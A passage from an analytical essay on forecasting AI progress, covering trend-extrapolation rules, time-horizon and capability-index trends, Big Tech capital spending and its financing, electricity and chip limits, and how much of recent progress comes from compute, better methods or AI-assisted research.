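The sum grows without limit because very long trends, though rare, are not rare enough to keep it finite. Stopping the count when the trend is 100 years old gives a mean of about 19 further years, and stopping at 1,000 years gives 35. Because the mean depends on the cutoff, the median is the only sensible summary.

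Most of the difficulty is with the number seven, because Alexander's rule uses the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch estimates that AI's trend did so in April 2024, when it sped up. The table applies the same formula to that date and two others.

| Start of the trend | Age in late 2026 | Changes within 1 year | Changes within 2 years | Median further life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
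| The speed-up of April 2024 | 2.6 years | 28% | 43% | 2.6 years |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 22% | 7 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 7% | 13% | 14 years |

The first row applies to forecasts that extend the current fast rate, and it gives not much better than even odds that this rate will last another two years. The second or third row can support the weaker claim that AI will keep improving at some rapid pace. The formula also doesn't predict whether the trend will speed up or slow down when it changes, and the last change was a speedup.

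The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People write essays about a trend when it is spectacular, which may be late in its life. Alexander offers the law only for someone who treats AI as a black box, and he thinks that anyone who knows something about the causes, such as the supply of data centres, should use that knowledge. So the law is mainly useful against sceptics who argue that AI's exponential will level off soon only because all exponentials eventually do.

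### What other technologies did

Alexander adds some cases in which forecasters repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that did not come. Year after year, the *World Energy Outlook* predicted that additions of solar power would stop growing, but they kept growing at about the same rate. United Nations demographers have likewise kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. By contrast, the airspeed record did level off. It rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by the next. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, no government or company saw a reason to pay for anything faster, and the record has stood since 1976. This is the pattern in the second model of Ge and colleagues, with no new curve after the last one.

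Examples can be found for either side, so measuring how often extrapolation works requires a sample that wasn't chosen to support a conclusion. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy and colleagues (2013) assembled cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. For each past date, they used only the data available by then to make forecasts by several rules, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The best rule was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. Because production tended to grow exponentially, the two rules mostly gave the same forecasts.

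If production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict slower progress, but Moore's law would not. AI's abilities have similarly risen both over time and with the resources that developers put in, so a graph of ability against date can't show which of the two matters.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which moves by the same average amount every year plus a random surprise of typical size K. Someone who estimates the average from m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead should expect a squared error of

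K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future surprises. The second comes from error in the estimated rate, and it grows with the square of τ because even a small error in the slope puts the forecast further off each year. Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on 53 technologies and found that the errors had about the spread it predicts, once they allowed for the tendency of one year's surprise to carry over into the next. That tendency makes the errors larger than the simple formula predicts.

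For AI, the formula can be used to calculate how much using only recent data increases the error. This table gives the typical error, as a multiple of K, for a trend estimated from seven years of data and for one estimated from the two years or so since the speed-up.

| Years ahead | Seven years of data | Two years of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
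| 7 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

Suppose, for illustration, that each year's growth in the time horizon typically differs from the trend by one doubling. A forecast four years ahead would then typically be off by a factor of about 6 if it were based on seven years of data, and by a factor of about 11 if it were based on two. Such a forecast has some value when the trend implies growth of more than a hundredfold over the same period, but it is far too imprecise to predict the year in which AI will first do a particular job.

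The record of these technologies supports extrapolation over a few years, but it is not quite the evidence that the trajectory argument needs. Long data series exist mainly for technologies that succeeded well enough for somebody to keep records. The data also measure cost, and a technology can become cheaper for decades without gaining new abilities. Finally, the formula allows for bad years but assumes that the average rate of improvement never changes, so it does not cover a case like airspeed, where that rate fell to zero.

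### What would settle it

Measurements over the next year or so could settle some of this. If a model has a 16-hour horizon, its successor a year later should have a horizon of about 58 hours at the doubling pace seen since 2019, about 110 hours at the pace since 2023, and about 280 hours at the pace since 2024. Measurements that could be off by a factor of two in either direction would distinguish the slowest pace from the fastest, but not either of them from the middle one. A successor still below 30 hours would be strong evidence of a slowdown. To make these measurements, METR needs tasks that take people several weeks, and it needs to time enough people on them that it no longer has to estimate most of the task lengths.

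The ECI is easier to keep up to date. Epoch's trend line won't reach 174, the present record, until about April 2027, so a winter without a new record would not be evidence against the trend. By the end of 2027 the line will be at 184, and if Epoch's prediction interval widens as it has so far, a best score below roughly 179 would be hard to reconcile with the trend. A rise of about 6 points a year, the pace before reasoning models, would suggest that the gains from reasoning had run out and nothing had replaced them.

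*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. If growth stays fast through 2027 without a new method as important as reinforcement learning, the idea that progress depends on a series of separate breakthroughs will look much weaker. If growth slows as predicted, the long-run rate since 2019 will have been the better one to extend.

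For people who care about AI's effect on work, figures like those Naam collected matter more than either curve. OpenAI and Google could publish them regularly, for the same kinds of task each time. If the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably doubles about as often as the benchmark does, the benchmark is an early indicator, ahead of real work by a year or two. If the gap keeps growing, the benchmark trend could continue for years and still be a poor guide to when AI will do most jobs.

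## Whether spending on AI can keep growing

Between 2023 and 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital expenditure almost fivefold. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies now means mostly data centres and the chips in them. The trajectory argument works only if the inputs to AI keep multiplying for some years (T3), and that depends heavily on a few companies' budgets.

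| Year | The four companies together | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | about $150 billion | – |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 67% |
| 2025 | about $380 billion | 52% |
| 2026 (company guidance) | $720–740 billion | about 90% |

The 2023 figure is the total from the companies' annual accounts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the guidance for 2026 and found that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, equal to 84% of their total for 2024. The 2025 figure is calculated from a July estimate by the bank UBS that spending would rise 76% in 2026, to $673 billion, which Masoni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Companies differ in how they count leased equipment, so the growth rates are approximate.

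Other published totals for 2026 go as high as about $1 trillion, mostly because they count different things. UBS's $673 billion covers the same four companies as the guidance but predates an increase in their plans later in July. Both UBS's total and the guidance include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. *美国AI资本开支*, a report by the Chinese brokerage 申万宏源, adds Oracle and gets more than $800 billion, or 2.5% of US output. Bank of America's $1 trillion is for data centres, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026), so it leaves out warehouses but includes smaller companies. The investment firm Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* also gives about $1 trillion, for "hyperscalers", the industry's term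 for the largest cloud companies. That total must cover more companies, or more kinds of spending, than the guidance does.

Comparing totals from different forecasters can give a growth rate that nobody forecast. Goldman Sachs expects spending of $1.2 trillion in 2027, which is 78% above UBS's total for 2026, but Goldman itself forecasts growth of 50%.

### Slower growth in 2027 and 2028

Amazon and Alphabet told investors in October that they would spend considerably more in 2027. Most forecasters agree, but expect the rate of growth to fall. The table combines the UBS, consensus and Bank of America figures with forecasts that 文 (2026) collected in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*.

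| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UBS (July) | The four companies | +25% | +6% |
| Analysts' consensus | The four and Oracle | +40% | +10% |
| Entext | The largest AI companies | about +25% | – |
| Goldman Sachs | The largest AI companies | +50% | – |
| JPMorgan | AI-related spending | almost double, to $1.4 trillion | roughly level from early in the year |
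| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | – | +12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | about −10% |
| Bank of America | Data centres | +45% a year on average | +45% a year on average |

Forecasts like these have been too low before. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected $2.9 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2028, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. If the present consensus is right, five companies alone will spend about $3.6 trillion over those years, though some of that will go to warehouses rather than AI infrastructure. The four companies also raised their spending plans for 2026 by a total of at least $80 billion between January and October. So the slowdown may come later than analysts expect, though their past mistakes don't show how much later.

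A slowdown matters a great deal to an argument built on exponential growth, even if spending sets a new record every year. If spending grew from $800 billion in 2026 at 94% a year, the consensus growth rate for 2026, it would reach $3 trillion in 2028. The consensus forecast for 2028 is $1.2 trillion. Spending doubles in just over a year at 94% growth, in two years at 40%, and in more than seven years at 10%.

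Growth in the stock of chips also slows, but with a delay. Suppose spending doubled every year until 2026 and then stayed level, while chip prices stayed constant and each chip lasted six years. The stock would still grow by 49% in 2027 and 32% in 2028, because far more chips would be bought than retired. From 2032 it would stop growing, because every new chip would replace an old one. Training compute could still rise for a time if chips became cheaper or developers put a larger share of them into their biggest training runs.

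### How many doublings are left

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so spending of $1 trillion is a little under 1% of it. Reaching 5% would mean $6 trillion a year, and 10% would mean $12 trillion. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(6) ≈ 2.6 for 5%, and log₂(12) ≈ 3.6 for 10%.

How long that takes depends on the growth rate.

| Growth in spending per year | Time to double | Years to 5% of output | Years to 10% of output |
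| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 18.8 | 26.1 |

These figures hold world output constant. If output grew by 5% a year in money terms, spending that grew by 40% a year would reach 5% of output in 6.2 years instead of 5.3.

Neither percentage is a fixed limit, but the world puts only about a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, including housing, roads and factories, so AI spending at 10% of output would be about two-fifths of all investment. If spending kept growing at its 2026 pace, it would reach 10% in 2030. That pace must therefore end within a few years unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster, which would raise the ceiling. The consensus that Apollo reports, $2 trillion by 2030, would take only one of the doublings. Forecasters evidently expect something else to slow spending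 long before it reaches 5% of world output.

### Profits and borrowing

Until recently, the largest companies paid for most of their data centres out of profits, but those profits can't cover much more spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left from their operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, although a European fine and a build-up of chips for sale contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. Raising the four companies' spending by another 40% in 2027 would take about $290 billion more, which would have to come from faster revenue growth or outside investors.

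One can estimate how much revenue the spending eventually requires. Alphabet puts about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose that $1 trillion of spending follows the same split, that the buildings last 20 years on average, and that investors want a return of 8% a year. Level yearly payments that recover the cost come to

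$650 billion × 0.216 + $350 billion × 0.102 ≈ $176 billion.

If companies spent $1 trillion every year, the payments on each year's spending would add up, passing $1 trillion a year by the sixth year, not counting electricity and staff. If chips went out of date after four years instead of six, companies would have to recover the chips' cost sooner, and the payments on one year's spending would start at about $232 billion a year instead of $176 billion.

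Borrowing can fill the gap for a while. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that a wider count of AI debt came to about $450 billion by October. JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise $450 billion from highly rated public bonds alone in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, but thinks the bond market is close to its limit. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, found that investor demand had already weakened by July, with orders for the bonds falling from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice.

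The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Alphabet's purchase commitments alone were $924 billion at the end of September. Such contracts make spending harder to cut in the near term, which supports T3, but they also leave the companies less room to borrow if revenue disappoints.

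The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. The Bank is mainly concerned that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread to others. It does not predict a collapse in AI investment, but it warns that the commitments could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

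Expectations did fall in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). In one week of November, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. Lower share prices do little immediate harm to Amazon or Microsoft, which don't depend on selling new shares, but they are a bigger problem for younger companies that do. Lower share prices also don't yet mean lower spending. In late November, the Bank still expected AI businesses to need more finance in 2027 than in 2026.

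### Electricity, chips and building sites

Spending on AI can add usable computing power only if there is enough electricity to run it. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), in its November *World Energy Outlook*, projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, nearly double their present use. Companies have planned much more than that, though the IEA doesn't expect them to build it all. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the market's current peak demand, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand.

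The IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with the largest spending forecasts. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data centres from 2027 to 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, or about $46 billion per gigawatt. If a data centre draws two-thirds of its capacity on average, the roughly 500 extra terawatt-hours in the IEA's projection would supply about 86 gigawatts of new capacity. At JPMorgan's price, that capacity would cost $4 trillion, or $800 billion a year over the five years to 2030, which is roughly what five companies are already spending.

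This calculation is rough. If data centres ran at half of capacity instead of two-thirds, the figure would be $1.1 trillion a year, and companies might also spend more on each gigawatt by replacing old chips in existing buildings. The *World Energy Outlook* also underestimated solar power year after year. Still, if the IEA is about right on electricity, spending on new data centres can't double many more times this decade.

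Chips are a separate limit. The IEA's outlook lists shortages of memory, advanced chip packaging and power equipment, as well as delays in grid connections, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Shortages can delay spending, as when Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. They can also raise prices, which increases spending without buying more computing, so a chart of capital expenditure would then overstate the growth of AI's inputs.

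The brokerage 申万宏源 examined US projects from 2003 to 2025 and found that a data centre took 11 months on average to get from plan to groundbreaking and another nine to completion. Large ones took longer, and developers shelved a third of planned projects before starting work. Projects already planned or under way therefore largely determine investment over the next year. The brokerage tried shelving rates of 20%, 33% and 45%, and in every case growth in US data-centre investment peaked around the end of 2026, though investment itself kept rising. Because of the delay, the market fall of autumn 2026 might not affect construction until late 2027, so strong spending in the first half of that year would be weak evidence that investors were still confident.

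Political opposition slows the construction of data centres. In July New York became the first US state to halt construction of large new ones, for one year, after complaints about electricity bills, water and the burden on local communities. The research firm Empirical Research estimates that about 70% of US projects face some pushback. Most of it probably delays projects or moves them elsewhere, since a company that New York turns away can build in another state. Opposition would limit total spending if the states with spare electricity followed New York. Investors took this possibility seriously in November, when the Democrats' midterm victory was among the worries behind the fall in AI shares, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026).

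### Whether revenue can keep up

People who expect spending to keep growing reply that customers are already paying for it. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) that cloud companies had sold out their capacity and had orders into 2028. Amazon believes its cloud division can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Meta admits that its AI agent, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

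If Amazon's forecast is right and other companies do equally well, $1 trillion a year of spending looks affordable. One company's cloud revenue could eventually match the yearly payments calculated above for the whole industry, though much of it would go on running costs. But the argument from revenue is convincing mainly if spending growth slows. Suppose cloud revenue grows by 40% a year. If spending follows the consensus, by 2028 revenue will have risen 96% and spending 54%, so the companies' finances will have improved. If spending instead grows by 94% a year, by 2028 there will be only about half as much revenue for each dollar of spending as in 2026.

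Some of the revenue also comes from AI investment itself. A chipmaker's sales to cloud companies are part of those companies' capital expenditure, so they can't show that the expenditure pays off. A cloud company's sales to an AI developer are better evidence, but only if the developer pays with money from its customers. If it pays with investors' money, the cloud company's order book depends on the same optimism about AI as the spending on data centres.

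The most useful figure would be the share of cloud revenue that comes from customers who pay for AI out of their own earnings, which the companies could publish. Without it, the best guide is free cash flow. If free cash flow recovers in 2027 while the four companies' spending rises by at least 35%, to $1 trillion or more, then revenue is paying for growth. If it recovers only because spending has levelled off, the companies will be financially healthy, but the result will count against T3. If spending keeps climbing while free cash flow stays near zero, growth will depend on lenders, whose orders for new bonds become public within days of each sale.

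## How much of the progress spending explains

Most forecasters expect spending on AI to grow more slowly in 2027 and 2028. How much this would slow AI progress depends on what developers have been buying. Larger training runs are the most visible purchase. Developers also pay for experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test which methods are worth using at full scale, and for the extra computing that lets a model reason for longer before it answers. They hire more researchers, and they buy data and training tasks for models to practise on, such as problems written by specialists with a way to check the answers.

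Figures for training compute leave out most of the spending on AI, including experiments, salaries and the computing used to produce each answer. Researchers credit better methods with whatever progress training compute doesn't explain, so their estimates of algorithmic progress include a good deal that came from this other spending.

### Dividing progress between compute and methods

The estimate that algorithmic progress is worth a factor of six each year comes from Ho and colleagues, and it relies on one equation:

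C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability on their common scale, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data behind it. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, within each of three generations of its Llama models. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

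The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and b accounted for about 0.30 of that. To gain that 0.30 from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by about 6 every year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The other 0.25 units correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

Since the two factors multiply, their shares of progress are in proportion to their logarithms:

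compute's share = ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 6) = 1.50 / 3.30 ≈ 46%.

Suppose growth in training compute falls to twofold a year. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, progress continues at (0.69 + 1.79) / 3.30, or 75%, of its old pace. If methods slow in the same proportion as compute, progress continues at 0.69 / 1.50, or 46%, of its old pace. A time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would then double every 9 months in the first case and every 15 months in the second. Starting from 16 hours, AI would reach tasks that take a working month in 2.6 years in the first case and 4.3 years in the second, instead of two years.

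Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to about 60-fold a year. The table repeats the calculation for several values in that range, with compute growing 4.5-fold before the slowdown and twofold after it.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute's share of progress | Pace after the slowdown, if methods are unaffected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 68% | 63% |
| 3.5-fold | 55% | 71% |
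| 6-fold | 46% | 75% |
| 20-fold | 33% | 82% |
| 60-fold | 27% | 86% |

If methods slow in proportion to compute, the pace is 46% in every row. If they don't slow, the pace varies by 23 percentage points across estimates of algorithmic progress that differ thirtyfold. At the sixfold estimate, the pace differs by 29 points depending on whether better methods need more compute. Forecasters have argued mostly about the rate of algorithmic progress, but its dependence on compute matters at least as much.

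### If better methods need more computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that methods would slow along with compute. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier that converts C into effective compute. The second equation, which is standard in the economics of research, describes how fast A improves. E is the compute used for experiments, and λ determines how much running more experiments helps. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain in A takes more experimenting than the last.

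Dividing the second equation by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay steady only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If developers stopped adding to their experimental computing, methods would keep improving for a while, but more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues then observe that time horizons and research computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total. It follows that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of research computing, so if the growth rate of research computing halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too.

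They tested part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family the methods are the same and only the compute varies, so a plot of time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for models that were too small or too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The line flattened a little at the top. This is decent support for the first equation, but it doesn't test the second, in which methods depend on compute.

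Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI progress using OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

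The model's dates already look too late, since time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the long-run rate it uses. The delays are the more useful result, but they depend on the assumption that computing, not people, limits research. Relaxing that assumption for human researchers changes little. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter more, because a company can add them far faster than it can hire people. The model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, the forecasters' term for AI improving AI at an accelerating rate without more hardware.

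### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from k, because a lower estimate of how much capability compute adds means that better methods must explain more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated yearly progress in methods at about fourfold and fivefold using the two older Llama generations, and about twentyfold using Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range was from no progress to fiftyfold. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons instead of benchmark scores and got 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

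The range is narrower when measured in capability units. Estimates based on the three Llama generations range from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year for gains from methods, out of a total of 0.55. Methods therefore account for between about half and three-quarters of progress, which is more useful to know than that they are worth 4 to 20 times as much compute.

The highest estimates measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. They depend on which model is being matched. Critics of the 60-fold figure point out that it relies heavily on the largest version of Llama 3.1 and on xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had apparently used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such a model is easier to match with less compute a year later than one that was trained efficiently.

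Reasoning models also inflate the estimates. They reach a given score with less training compute partly because they do more computing for each answer. Anyone who counts only training compute treats the whole reduction as a saving, although the developer or the customer pays for the extra computing later. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, causes a similar problem. The small model seems to need little compute because its total leaves out the large model's training run. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

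Some methods also help more at larger scales, which matters most for the argument from investment. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM in 2017–2018. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. The usual accounting would attribute a fourfold gain to the technique, but a developer who could afford only the smaller run would get hardly any of that gain. To that extent, spending on larger runs explains some of the progress that estimates attribute to methods.

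Davidson thinks the effect is small for the leading companies. He guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time, so most of the gains they record would remain if compute stopped growing. No company has published the data that would confirm this. The effect is larger for comparisons over many years, such as the one between transformers and LSTMs.

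### Kaplan's figures

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and said that public estimates had typically been too high.

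Part of his evidence concerns pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Loss falls as pre-training improves, whether because of more compute or better methods. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
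| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5's better pre-training added only 10. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had similar losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Larger pre-training runs did not produce the o3 and Claude gains. But reinforcement learning takes computing power, and o1 and o3 also use more of it for each answer, so spending outside pre-training could still explain much of the progress.

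The figure of 10²⁶ operations is more striking because it covers whole training runs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment there that the claim is about "most" models, so Mythos and Fable, the largest models and the ones that set the records, could have used more.

Anthropic says that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It has filed to sell shares to the public, and it gains if investors believe that it gets more out of each chip than its rivals do. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for regulating models trained with as few as 10²⁵ operations, a threshold he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He also said that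 Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other companies. If it does, its figures are a poor guide to how much the others depend on compute.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is not a contradiction, because final training runs use only a small part of a company's research compute. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about a tenth, relying on an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. Most of the rest goes on experiments, which researchers use to find better methods.

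The argument from investment therefore survives, but it is less useful for forecasting. T2, the premise that growing inputs caused much of the improvement, remains plausible if the inputs include computing for experiments. But while scaling laws let a developer predict roughly how much a larger pre-training run will reduce loss, no comparable method predicts what researchers will discover by spending another billion dollars on experiments. Aschenbrenner's straight line was appealing in large part because training compute had grown steadily. If most of the progress came from methods, the line mainly records how often researchers have succeeded, and extending it means assuming that they will keep succeeding at a similar rate.

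### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on what has driven recent progress comes from METR's research for its estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

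The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz notes that including unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate, since an earlier one without the latest of them was about 1.7. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

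Given that last number, Anthropic may have been partly catching up. Todd raised this possibility earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above trend, because Anthropic had previously lagged on the ECI. He also suggested that the company might have made one unusually large jump in training compute, bringing forward progress it couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research.

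METR agrees that things other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. However, AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

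If this is right, AI must be speeding up research by much more than a factor of two. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year and methods improving sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold. Twice that pace is 27², or 729-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only 4.5-fold, methods must supply the other factor of 162. On a logarithmic scale that is

ln 162 / ln 6 ≈ 2.8

times their old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure, 2.5 to 3, and goes a step further. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the researchers, they must work about 2.8², or 8, times as fast. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about 12.

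A factor of ten is a lot to infer from benchmark scores, and more direct evidence supports a smaller figure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, started from Anthropic's report that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code was as good and concise as before.

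### Whether AI or computing deserves the credit

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out training compute as a cause but not computing for research. If AI lets a researcher test many more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give that researcher more chips to test them on. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

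software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies the labour and the company multiplies the computing by the same factor, AI accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up. If we apply that share to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and research computing for 36%, with 20% unexplained.

This matters for Cotra's estimate. In the same model, if methods must improve 2.8 times as fast and research computing grows no faster than before, researchers have to become 2.8^(1/0.55), or about 6.5, times as productive. If the company increases computing in step with their productivity, they need to become only 2.8 times as productive, which is fairly close to the minimum that Kwa's calculation supports.

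One of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits Tadepalli's account. The weak point of his account is the assumption that extra computing always costs the same. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of Tadepalli's post, METR's figure stands only if the cost of additional computing rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments can't serve customers, so costs do rise to some extent, though 2.5-fold seems steep.

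The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more computing because AI had made its researchers faster, the acceleration needed both, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. But the two accounts imply different effects from a shortage of money or chips. If Tadepalli is right, spending remains central to AI progress, and a shortage would remove much of the acceleration. If METR is right, the acceleration would mostly continue. METR expected no significant shortage of computing for experiments over the next twelve months, which would be true on either account if Anthropic can keep buying chips.

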